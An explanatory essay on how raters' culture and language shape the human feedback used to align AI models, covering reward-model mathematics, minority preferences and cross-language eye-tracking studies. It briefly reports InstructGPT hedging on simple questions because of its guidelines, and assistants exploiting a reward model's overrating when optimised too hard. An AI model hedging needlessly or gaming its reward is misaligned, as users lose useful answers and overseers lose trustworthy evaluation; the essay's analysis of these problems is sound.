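# Cultural and linguistic variation in the human signals used for AI alignment

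## What human signals are and who supplies them

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude starts out as a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. At this stage it may not do what a user asks. In an example from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's model GPT-3 was asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog and replied with three more writing assignments. Developers turn the model into an assistant through further training, called post-training, and much of that training has relied on people who compare answers, rate them or mark them as harmful.

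A human signal is anything people say or do that someone records and uses to train or evaluate an AI system. The people who supply these signals are few compared with the people who use the resulting systems. Their first language, country and ideas about good manners may each affect what they choose. If people in Lagos or Osaka would have chosen differently, an assistant trained on the original choices gives them responses shaped by another group's habits. Evidence on how often this happens and how much it matters comes from psychology, survey research and studies of reading, as well as from machine learning.

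### How a model learns from comparisons

Ouyang and colleagues described a three-step method and used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for the work. Papers call such people labellers or annotators, but "rater" is a plainer word for someone whose judgements become training or test data.

The raters began by writing good answers themselves. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts, most of which the raters also wrote.

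Next, the model produced between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a rater ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser, so the 33,000 prompts yielded a much larger number of pairs. Such comparisons are called preference data. OpenAI used them to train a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, or score. Training pushes the preferred answer's score above the rejected answer's, using a formula explained in the next section.

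In the last step, the assistant answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the assistant close to the imitation-trained model, because an assistant optimized too strongly for the score tends to give answers that the reward model overrates.

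Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and they even preferred a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. But in the last step of training, a reward model based on the choices of a few dozen people scores the answers, and no person looks at them individually. The reward model can score any answer, including answers in languages that none of those people read.

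Ouyang and colleagues checked whether the result held for other people. They hired new raters who had supplied no training data, and these raters preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. They also split their original raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy fell only from 72.4% on the groups used for training to 69.6% on the group left out. This is decent evidence that the model had not merely learned the tastes of particular individuals. We can infer little from it about other cultures, since the new raters came from the same two hiring channels and the five groups all came from one team.

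### Explicit and behavioural signals

An explicit signal is a judgement that a person gives on request, such as a choice between two answers. A 2026 course for survey researchers by the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) lists typical requests: which response is better, whether content is harmful, and how good an answer is on a scale from 1 to 7.

A behavioural signal is a trace of what people do while they read or use a system. For example, an eye tracker can record how long a reader's eyes rest on each word of an answer. In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) fed such measures into a reward model, although they generated the gaze data with a prediction model instead of recording new readers. Behavioural signals are appealing partly because researchers don't have to ask people anything. But the paper's claim that eye-tracking, unlike questionnaires,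 "does not suffer from human biases" seems too strong. A long look can mean interest, but it can also mean that the word is rare or that the reader learned the language late.

Whether a signal is explicit or implicit depends on what the act means, not on the equipment used. Pressing a thumbs-down button counts as explicit because it expresses a judgement, even though it is a click.

### Psychology's narrow samples

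Psychologists faced the problem of narrow samples well before AI developers did. In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) coined the label WEIRD for people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. They cite an analysis of leading journals in six branches of psychology from 2003 to 2007, in which 68% of research subjects came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialised countries, which hold about 12% of the world's population. In one leading journal of social psychology, 67% of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates taking psychology courses. Henrich and colleagues calculated that a random American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to take part in a study as a random person from outside the West.

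A narrow sample is a problem only if people differ in the respect being studied. Henrich and colleagues reviewed experiments comparing populations and found substantial differences in visual perception, fairness, cooperation and moral reasoning, among other areas, with WEIRD subjects often at the extreme. They expect a full accounting to reveal many similarities too, but they object that researchers who study only one population cannot tell which traits are shared.

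They also say that a researcher might still generalise from a narrow sample if there is good evidence that the trait varies little, or if the sample is near the middle of the human range. Both conditions apply readily to reward models. Preferences about whether a sum is correct probably meet the first condition, but preferences about tact, modesty or offence are much less likely to.

In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues apply the question to language models. They focus mostly on the text that models learn from, but they also ask whose feedback companies use to suppress harmful output, because societies differ in what they consider harmful or offensive.

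### Who the raters have been

Many of the raters for InstructGPT came from outside the West. Nineteen of them answered a voluntary survey, and 22% gave their nationality as Filipino, 22% as Bangladeshi and 17% as American. The others came from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. In a group this small, 22% is about four people, so the survey can't support much more detailed claims about where the raters came from. The respondents were also not typical of their own countries, since nearly nine in ten held a university degree and about three quarters were under 35.

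OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes its raters as "more likely to be White and American", but its survey table also lists 30% as Filipino. The recruitment channels explain some of this mix. OpenAI found raters for its later InstructGPT project through the data company Scale AI and the freelance platform Upwork. Eco-Business' *AI boom is dream and nightmare for workers in Global South* describes the Philippines as a long-standing outsourcing destination with a young, English-speaking population, where competition for annotation work on Upwork is stiff. People in the United States do this work too, and the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers there.

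The ratings used to train InstructGPT reflected the views of OpenAI's researchers as well as the raters' own preferences. The researchers wrote the instructions, answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and chose raters partly by how well they agreed with the researchers' own labels. Applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, with a soft cut-off of 75% agreement. An applicant in Dhaka who disagreed with the researchers about what was offensive was therefore less likely to get the job. Over 96% of the prompts were in English, and raters sometimes used a translation service to judge simple requests in languages they did not speak.

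OpenAI did make some effort to account for cultural differences. It asked applicants which cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech for, and it specified in its instructions that "football" should not mean American football. But a team in an American office thought of these corrections, and it could only correct for the differences it knew about.

The instructions given to raters may affect how the trained model answers. InstructGPT tended to hedge. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their own guidelines caused this. They had told raters to reward humility about uncertain knowledge, and they think the raters therefore favored answers that hedged and the reward model learned that preference. They did not test this explanation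 by training a second model under different instructions, so it remains a plausible guess.

Raters' backgrounds matter too, because no set of instructions covers every case. The InstructGPT raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, but most comparisons had only one rater, so the preference data mostly do not show where raters would have disagreed. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) collected 45,000 judgements on tasks such as rating offensiveness and politeness from 1,484 raters who matched the US population by sex, age and race. They conclude that raters are not interchangeable, even within one country.

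A preference label from this kind of project thus reflects both what the rater thinks and what the rater believes the guidelines require, and a table of raters' nationalities cannot separate the two. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure aligns the model to "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)" rather than to human values in general.

### AI feedback, written principles and what is left for people

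Since 2022, developers have given part of the raters' job to AI. In the basic version, which Lopez-Cardona and colleagues describe as faster and cheaper than paying people, a language model picks the better of two answers and a reward model trains on those picks. In a related method, which Nolan (2026) describes in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, the model criticises its own answers against written principles and revises them.

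Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, calls its principles a constitution. Its current approach goes beyond self-criticism. Anthropic describes on its research blog how it trains Claude on synthetic documents that fit the constitution, demonstrations of good responses to difficult questions, and varied reinforcement learning tasks.

People are still part of the process. The Claude 4 system card (2025), as quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, listed data from labelling services, paid contractors and users who had opted in. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 briefly describes crowd workers who come through data-work platforms and do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to make the model misbehave). The passage does not give their number or countries. Anthropic's *Public Summary of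 Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning. It adds that training may draw on chats that users have flagged with thumbs or feedback buttons, chats from users who allow it, and data from employees' use of internal models.

These documents cover one company, and other laboratories may recruit and train quite differently.

Feedback buttons could in principle greatly widen the pool of people who supply human signals. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a paper on whose culture and values such training carries, describes the fact that OpenAI's users in 193 countries can now give feedback as a significant improvement. But users who can give feedback may not do so, and without counts by country or language, nobody outside the company can tell which users supply most of it.

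Written principles also have authors, so they raise the same question as InstructGPT's guidelines. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) names two lead authors, three other individuals, "several Claude models" and many further contributors, and thanks external reviewers. It says that it plays a crucial role in training. Fewer raters may be involved in applying written principles, and the choices of the people who write them matter more.

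### Three reasons a signal may not carry over

Suppose someone shows an assistant a business plan and asks, in English, whether it will work. The assistant answers, "No. The pricing is dead in the water. Fix that first." On a scale from 1 to 7, raters in country A give this answer an average of 3 and raters in country B give it an average of 6. At least three quite different explanations are possible.

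People in A and B may have different values, so that people in A want the same criticism in a gentler form and people in B do not.

Or raters in A may rarely give high marks, whatever they are judging. This would be a response style, which is a habit in how someone uses a scale or answers questions that is unrelated to what they are judging.

The last possibility is a processing difference, which comes from the language or script being read rather than from what the reader wants. Raters in A may have learned English at school without learning the idiom "dead in the water", and may therefore take it for an insult or for nonsense.

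The single pair of ratings is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. It helps to also collect ratings of a softened answer with the same content and of a version in the raters' first language. The numbers below are invented to show the patterns.

| Explanation | A, blunt | A, softened | B, blunt | B, softened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value difference | 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Response style | 3 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
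| Processing difference, A reads English | 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Processing difference, A reads its first language | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

With a response style, raters in both countries score the blunt answer one point higher, and the gap between the countries arises only because they use different parts of the scale. Asking raters to choose between the two answers would remove this gap, although other answering habits, such as favouring the first option, could still affect the results. The processing difference is harder to spot because it looks exactly like a value difference in the English ratings, and only changing the language reveals it. Even this test is imperfect, since people may expect different manners in each of their languages, and a translator may unintentionally soften the answer.

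Each cause also needs a different remedy. A developer can correct for a response style with statistics, and for a processing difference by collecting judgements in the reader's own language. Neither method helps with a value difference, where the two groups really do want different answers. Someone then has to decide whose preference the assistant follows, or build an assistant that adapts. Ouyang and colleagues suggest models that adjust to particular groups' preferences, but note that this leaves open which groups get a say. In practice, the causes can occur together.

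Behavioural signals have the same problem. An eye tracker would probably record readers in A lingering on "dead in the water", and a system that treats long looks as a sign of interest would give the phrase a higher score.

Shared guidelines can also hide a value difference altogether. The InstructGPT instructions called for clear language and no rambling. Askell and colleagues praise the knowledgeable friend who will "speak frankly". They mainly mean that such a friend offers substance rather than timid advice, but a reader could easily think they are endorsing bluntness. A conscientious rater in country A following such rules may give the blunt answer a 6 while privately finding it rude. The two countries' ratings would then match, but this would show only that both groups had read the same instructions.

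## How pooled choices become a single standard in a reward model

Training a reward model can remove real differences in values, even when raters' choices record them. If people in two countries prefer different answers to the same prompt, the model still gives each answer a single score for both groups. The training formula determines how much each group counts towards that score, whether or not the developer has considered it.

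### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. They assumed that every option has a hidden score and that the chance of someone choosing one option over another depends only on the difference between the two scores. For a prompt x and answers y₁ and y₂ with rewards r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂):

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

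The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A reward gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Conversely, if raters choose y₁ with probability p, the matching gap is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds.

During training, each recorded choice adds a loss of

−ln σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser))

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the other and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. When raters split over the same two answers, their opposing effects on the scores cancel out when the predicted probability of choosing an answer equals the share of raters who chose it.

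*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) formally states the assumption that one reward function explains all the comparisons. Under that assumption, disagreement between raters is noise, and a 60–40 split means that the two answers are nearly as good as each other. But the same split would arise if 60% of raters firmly wanted one answer and 40% firmly wanted the other. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that a mixture of different Bradley-Terry raters does not in general follow a Bradley-Terry model. More data won't fix this, because no single reward function fits such a population.

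### Two groups and two answers

Take the person who asks whether a business plan will work, and suppose the assistant can give either a direct answer or a deferential one. Group A makes up 80% of the raters and picks the direct answer 70% of the time. Group B makes up the other 20% and picks it 20% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) The pooled rate for the direct answer is

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60

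and the learned reward gap is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405 in favour of directness. So far the damage is modest. The reward model predicts a 60–40 split, which is correct for the pool, though not for either group.

The assistant then trains on this reward. The penalty that keeps it near its starting point is usually a constant β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If training reaches its optimum, the result has a known form, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use to study how training treats minority preferences:

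new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(reward / β)

With β = 0.1, dividing the gap of 0.405 by β gives 4.05, so training multiplies the odds of a direct answer by e^4.05, or about 58. An assistant that initially gave direct and deferential answers equally often now answers directly about 98% of the time. Group B prefers the deferential answer in 80% of comparisons but gets it in about 2% of replies.

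The pooled choices determine which answer wins here, and the weak penalty widens its margin. Xiao and colleagues point out that an assistant with an even start and β = 1 would reproduce the reward model's preferences exactly, giving 60% direct answers here. They also show that distortion can occur even if the reward model is perfect, because the assistant inherits the biases of the model it started from. With β = 0.1, an assistant that began with 10% direct answers would end at 87%, and one that began with 90% would end at 99.8%. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, the starting odds were often extremely lopsided, so an even start is probably unusual. Developers often stop training early, which softens the effect, so 98% is better read as the limit that training approaches than as a forecast.

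A natural response is to hire more raters from group B. The table shows what happens if β stays at 0.1 and only the mix of raters changes.

| Group B's share of raters | Pooled rate for the direct answer | Direct answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 98% |
| 30% | 55% | 88% |
| 40% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 45% | 12% |

When the two groups are equal in number, the assistant follows group B's preference because it is stronger than group A's. A different mix can change which group the assistant suits, but no mix suits both. When group B makes up 40% of the mix, the assistant is equally likely to give either group's preferred answer, whoever is asking.

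One defense of the 98% is that, if the assistant has no information about which group a person belongs to, always answering directly gives people the answer they would have picked 60% of the time, while a 60–40 mixture of answers does so only 52% of the time. But an assistant with that information could be direct with A and deferential with B, which would match people's choices 72% of the time. Most of group B's loss in this example comes from the assistant lacking that information.

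### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's feedback but isn't an input to the reward model, such as a rater's identity or the instructions the rater was following. They imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions and learns from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These wealthier customers would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention them less. Most users gain slightly, while a few miss information they need to afford college.

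Their main theorem shows that when feedback has hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count. This measure, which comes from an 18th-century voting rule, is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers an answer to a randomly chosen alternative. This is because, at the optimum, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual average win rate. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

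With two answers, the Borda count favours the majority's choice, but with three or more it can favour an answer that nobody much wants. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of reader. One strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average reward, but the medium summary comes first because it wins about 50.3% of its comparisons with each of them. A partly softened verdict on the business plan could win in the same way. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe this tendency more favourably, as choosing a compromise that no group strongly opposes, but they also note the classic complaint that the Borda count rewards blandness.

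The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the raters happen to see. Shirali and colleagues estimated the preferences of political groups from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. For 306 of the questions, they could alter the ranking just by changing how often each option appeared in comparisons, and for 136 of them they could change the top option. So the model that generates the candidate answers has some influence over which norm ranks first, even if the raters and their opinions stay the same.

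Pooling is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. A tired rater's careless mistakes might come close to meeting this condition. A norm about deference does not meet it, because the norm systematically favors one kind of answer over another. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover average utility from comparisons alone.

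Some developers skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons, usually with a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Shirali and colleagues show that DPO also follows the Borda count, so it has the same problem. Other developers discard disagreement before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems reduce several raters' judgements to a majority vote. With three randomly drawn raters per comparison, this would raise the direct answer's share in the worked example from 60% to 65%. Ali, Zhao and colleagues found in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* that models trained on all the individual ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than models trained on majority votes.

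### What a single reward costs the smaller group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) treats the raters as a set of groups with different choice probabilities. Training then recovers the average of these probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data. The paper proves that the pooled reward must differ from a group's own reward by at least a minimum amount. This minimum depends on how distinctive the group's preferences are, multiplied by the share of the data from other groups. The worked example has the same structure. The two groups' rates for the direct answer are 50 points apart, and the pooled rate is 10 points from group A's (50 × 0.2) but 40 points from group B's (50 × 0.8).

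The paper then derives a minimum for how far the trained assistant falls short of the best one for a given group, and calls this an impossibility result. The name makes the result sound more surprising than it is, since one score cannot equal two different scores. The more useful finding is that the minimum rises as the group gets smaller, as its preferences get more distinctive and as the KL penalty gets weaker.

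Chakraborty and colleagues also ran a small experiment with GPT-2, in which 80% of the preference data favoured film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% favoured short ones. The model trained on the pooled reward wrote positive reviews and ignored brevity. In a larger experiment, GPT-4 simulated two groups of raters with different preferences, and the researchers varied the ratio between the groups. A single reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70% accuracy when the groups were equal in size. Its accuracy for that group fell to 49% at a ratio of two to one and 42% at ten to one, while its accuracy for the larger group rose from 67% to 72%. Most of the fall had happened by two to one, so even a sizeable minority can lose out. The researchers chose these conflicting preferences themselves, so the experiments support the mathematics but don't measure how much real populations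 differ.

They propose inferring the groups from patterns in people's choices, training a reward model for each, and then training the assistant to maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off. Shirali and colleagues object that comparisons cannot identify the worst-off group, because choices reveal only differences between rewards. Adding 10 to every reward in group A would fit the data equally well but could change which group is worst off. They favour maximising the average reward, though they accept that the choice is social and political and that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

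### What anonymous comparisons leave out

Pooling may not serve users well even on average, as Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) show in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They describe the single reward model as the tastes of a "mythical user" and use distortion to measure how much utility is lost by serving this user. Distortion is the highest average utility that any assistant could achieve divided by the average utility that training actually achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that, in that case, users get on average half the utility they could have had.

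The results depend on s, a measure of how reliably people choose the answer they value more. At s = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99% of the time. If each user supplies a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about s/2 when s is large, and for s = 5 the exact limit is about 2.5. Standard reward-model training can produce about twice this distortion. If the assistant must also stay close to its starting point, the distortion can grow exponentially with s. Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit by dropping the single score and looking for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average. These are worst cases across every possible population, and the distortion in a real population may well be much lower.

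The limit exists because a choice does not reveal how much the rater cared. Halpern and colleagues explain that with one comparison per person, a population that is indifferent between two answers looks the same as one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Two linked comparisons from each person are enough to tell the two populations apart under fairly mild conditions. This seems easy to do, since it mostly requires developers to record which rater made each choice.

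Behavioural signals might help too. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the time people take to choose to estimate how strong their preference is, on the theory that close calls take longer. In an international pool of raters, a slow choice may also mean that the rater is reading a second language, so the method could underestimate how strong the preference is.

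### When the prompt reveals the group

These results apply to differences that are missing from the reward model's input, but that input includes the prompt as well as the answer. If group A always writes in English and group B always writes in its own language, the reward model can learn a gap of 0.85 in favour of directness for English prompts and a gap of 1.39 in favour of deference for the others. Language is then no longer hidden context, so the theorems do not prevent one reward model from serving both groups.

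I think this is the best reply to the claim that a single reward model must impose a single norm, and some evidence supports it.

*CRISP* (2026) describes reward models trained on preferences between responses to culturally specific scenarios. On two benchmarks, these models selected better responses than general-purpose reward models did, including much larger ones.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) study assistants that know something about the user, for example from saved instructions or memory. They simulated one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees and trained a system that could serve different groups differently. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, which ignores groups. But they prove that the worst-case limit doesn't change if the available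 information is unrelated to what people want. Guaranteeing the same accuracy also takes a dataset 20 times as large for a group that makes up 1% of users as for one that makes up 20%.

The reply also holds only if people from group B judged the responses to group B's prompts. InstructGPT's prompts, for example, were almost all in English. A reward model trained on such data can recognise another language without having learned anything about what its speakers prefer. Because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, its scores in a language with few comparisons will probably reflect what it learned from English.

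Many differences between groups don't show in the prompt. A question about a business plan, typed in English, can look the same whether it comes from Lagos or London. When the prompt's language identifies only some members of a group, the rest can end up worse off. If half of group B writes in English, its members make up only 11% of the English-language raters, and the pooled rate of choosing the direct answer on English prompts rises from 60% to 64%. After training with β = 0.1, the assistant answers English prompts directly 99.7% of the time, up from 98%.

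The same averaging happens within each group. Members of group B chose the direct answer in 20% of comparisons, but an assistant that recognised their language and was trained with the same penalty would almost never give it to them. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) explores an alternative in which a model infers each person's reward from a few of their own choices instead of from the group's.

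## Eye-tracking studies of reading in different languages

Gaze data are not affected by rating habits, such as rarely giving high marks, but they are very sensitive to differences in how readers process text. Readers' eyes move differently over Finnish and Korean, even when the texts have the same content, and differently again over a language learned at school. Psychologists have measured these differences, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI, and their results help show which parts of a gaze record could mean the same thing for every reader.

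### What an eye tracker measures

A reader's eyes rest on one spot in a line of text, often for 200 to 250 milliseconds (ms), and then jump rapidly to another. *Eye-Tracking-while-Reading* (Jakobi, Reich and colleagues, 2026) calls each rest a fixation and each jump a saccade. Readers take in visual information during fixations and very little during saccades. The eye tracker records only times and positions on the screen. Software groups these into fixations and assigns each fixation to a word.

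Suppose someone reads "The pricing is dead in the water. Fix that first." The reader looks at "pricing" for 220 ms, at the start of "dead" for 240 ms, at the end of "dead" for 110 ms and at "water" for 230 ms. The reader then looks back at "dead" for 180 ms before going on to "Fix". Researchers would calculate the following measures from these invented times.

| Measure | Definition | In the example | Usual interpretation |
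|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping | The reader never fixates the word | "The", "is", "in", "the" | The word is short or easy to guess |
| First fixation duration | Length of the first fixation on the word | 240 ms for "dead" | Recognising the word |
| Gaze duration | All fixations on the word before the eyes first leave it | 350 ms for "dead" | Recognising the word and retrieving its meaning |
| Go-past time | Time from first fixating the word to moving beyond it, including looks back | 410 ms for "water" | Trouble fitting the word into the sentence |
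| Total reading time | All fixations on the word, whenever they happen | 530 ms for "dead" | Overall effort, including rereading |

The last column contains assumptions about what goes on in the reader's mind. *Bilingual Language Models Capture Cross-Linguistic Influence in Second-Language Reading* (Issam, Winther and Frank, 2026) treats first fixation and gaze duration as early measures, which are supposed to capture word recognition, and go-past time and total reading time as late measures, which are supposed to capture how the reader builds a sentence's meaning. None of these measures shows whether the reader likes the text.

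The numbers also depend on the software's settings. Jakobi and colleagues point out that a minimum fixation length of 150 ms gives different results from a minimum of 50 ms. In the example, the 150 ms minimum would delete the 110 ms fixation and cut the gaze duration for "dead" from 350 ms to 240 ms. The reliability of comparisons between languages therefore depends on how closely the laboratories' methods match.

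### The dominance of English

Most of what psychologists know about reading comes from English, which may be a poor guide to other languages. David Share argued in *On the Anglocentricities of current reading research and practice* (2008) that English spelling is an outlier because its letters correspond to its sounds so irregularly. For example, "ough" sounds different in "tough", "though" and "through", whereas Finnish spelling is a reliable guide to sound. Researchers who study mainly English can spend a great deal of effort on how readers cope with irregular spelling, which is a much smaller problem for most readers of other alphabetic languages.

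In *Over-reliance on English hinders cognitive science* (2022), Blasi, Henrich and colleagues argue more broadly that English speakers dominate the study of the mind, both as subjects and as scientists. They say researchers therefore pay too much attention to features that English happens to have and generalise from English speakers to everyone. Their argument parallels the criticism of WEIRD samples, which concerns over-reliance on one type of society rather than one language.

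Siegelman, Schroeder and colleagues (2022), in *Expanding horizons of cross-linguistic research on reading*, recorded which languages were studied in 1,078 eye-tracking papers published from 2000 to 2018. English appeared in 620 papers (57.5%), followed by Chinese (11%) and German (9.7%). Arabic appeared in four papers and Urdu in one. Only 40 papers compared languages directly, of which 37 compared two languages and three compared three.

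Siegelman and colleagues offer these figures as an estimate. They searched one database using English terms, so they probably missed some work published in other languages. Even a large correction would leave few comparisons between languages, though, and researchers need these to tell whether a finding applies to reading in general or only to reading English.

*Universality in eye movements and reading* (Liversedge and colleagues, 2016) used closely matched passages in Chinese, English and Finnish. These languages look very different in print. Chinese has dense characters and no spaces between words, and Finnish builds long words out of parts that English would write separately. Liversedge and colleagues found that the statistical models that best described reading behaviour were similar in several respects across the three languages, and they took this as a sign of universal processes.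 Using such different languages made this a demanding test, but they differ in so many ways at once that comparing three of them cannot show which difference is responsible when reading behaviour diverges.

### The Multilingual Eye-Movement Corpus

Siegelman and colleagues set up the Multilingual Eye-Movement Corpus (MECO) to cover many more languages. In the first wave, 580 people, nearly all of them university students, read 12 short encyclopedia-style texts in their first language. The 13 languages were Dutch, English, Estonian, Finnish, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian, Korean, Norwegian, Russian, Spanish and Turkish. Five of the texts were translations of the same English originals, and the researchers generally had someone else translate them back into English to check the meaning. The other seven covered the same topics in every language, such as beekeeping, but did not match sentence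 by sentence. The laboratories used similar eye trackers and the same software.

Languages differed most in how often readers skipped words. Language accounted for 46% of the variation in skipping rates, but less of the variation in how long readers spent on the words they fixated (5% for first fixation duration, 16% for gaze duration and 13% for total reading time). Results for the translated and untranslated texts were very similar, so imperfect translation is unlikely to explain the pattern.

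Word length explains most of the difference in skipping. Korean words in the texts averaged 2.9 characters, and readers skipped an estimated 29% of words of that length. Finnish words averaged 7.8 characters, and readers skipped about 6% of words of that length. The other languages fell close to a straight line between these two, with a correlation of −0.88 between average word length and skipping. Estonian also has long words, and at least 29 of its 52 readers skipped fewer than 21.6% of all the words they saw. (That figure includes short words, which people skip more often, so it is not directly comparable with the 6% for Finnish.)

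When Siegelman and colleagues grouped languages by their readers' eye movements, the groups did not follow language families. Spanish, for example, was closer to Korean than to Italian. The only group with an obvious explanation was Finnish, Estonian and Turkish, the three languages with the longest words.

These results make raw times per word a poor basis for comparing readers. Suppose Korean and Finnish readers both spend 250 ms on each average-length word they fixate. Counting skipped words as zero, as some studies do, gives an average of 178 ms in Korean and 235 ms in Finnish. The whole gap comes from skipping, but it makes Finnish readers appear to give each word a third more attention.

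The amount of content in a word also varies between languages. The five translated texts contain 637 words in Finnish, 907 in English and 1,078 in Spanish. A Finnish reader may therefore spend longer on each word than an English reader and still read the same content in the same time. Characters are no better as a common unit, because one Korean character usually stands for two or three sounds.

Some apparent differences between languages may really be differences between groups of students. The Norwegian readers made shorter and fewer fixations than most others and skipped more, but they answered only 65% of the questions on the translated texts correctly. Siegelman and colleagues suspect that this group read rather superficially. With only one university per language, nobody could tell whether the cause was the language or this group of students.

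The second wave partly addressed this problem. Siegelman, Schroeder and colleagues (2025), in *Wave 2 of the Multilingual Eye-Movement Corpus (MECO)*, report on 654 more readers of 13 languages in 15 countries. They collected new samples for English, German, Russian and Spanish, and tested Hindi readers at two universities. They also added Basque, Brazilian Portuguese, Danish, Icelandic, Serbian and Mandarin Chinese, with separate groups for simplified and traditional characters. MECO now covers 21 languages.

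The new languages make the first wave's result on viewing times look a little less general. Readers of Basque and Hindi made more and longer fixations than most other groups. Average times were still fairly close across the samples, mostly 200 to 250 ms for first fixations and 250 to 300 ms for gaze durations. Chinese readers skipped more words and looked back more often than readers of other languages, probably because Chinese words have very few characters. But Chinese writing does not mark where words end, so experts had to divide the text into words, and a different division would change the skipping rate even if people read the same way.

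Siegelman and colleagues suggest that Hindi's complex script and word forms contribute to the long fixations in Hindi. Limited practice may also contribute, because a person's first language is not always the language they read most. Both groups of Hindi readers studied at universities that teach in English, and many had gone to English-language schools. Students at one of the two universities rated their Hindi reading at 7.4 out of 10 on average, while most groups in the second wave rated their first-language reading above 9.

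### Predictability in eleven languages

Readers also spend longer on words they don't expect. Surprisal theory puts this in mathematical form, by measuring how unexpected a word is given the words before it:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ p(word | preceding words)

Surprisal is measured in bits. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has 10 bits. Researchers cannot observe a reader's expectations directly, so they take the probabilities from a language model.

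Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages*, applied the theory to the first wave of MECO, leaving out Norwegian and Estonian because their multilingual model did not support them. They tested three hypotheses:

- Surprisal predicts reading times.
- Contextual entropy, which is the surprisal a reader should expect before seeing the next word, also predicts reading times.
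- The relationship between surprisal and reading time is a straight line.

Contextual entropy averages surprisal over every word that could come next, weighted by its probability:

H = −Σ p(word | preceding words) × log₂ p(word | preceding words)

If entropy matters, readers slow down because they expect something hard to predict, whereas if only surprisal matters, they are reacting to the word they have just read.

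For each language, Wilcox and colleagues first predicted reading times from the length and frequency of each word and the two words before it. They then added surprisal and checked whether this improved the predictions for words they had not used to fit the statistical model.

The results supported the first hypothesis. Surprisal from the multilingual model significantly improved predictions of gaze duration and total reading time in all 11 languages. Each extra bit of surprisal added about 2 to 4 ms to gaze duration, with the smallest effect in Hebrew. The pattern was similar, though less consistent, with separate models that were each trained on about 30 million words of one language, so the result does not seem to depend on English having far more training text than Turkish.

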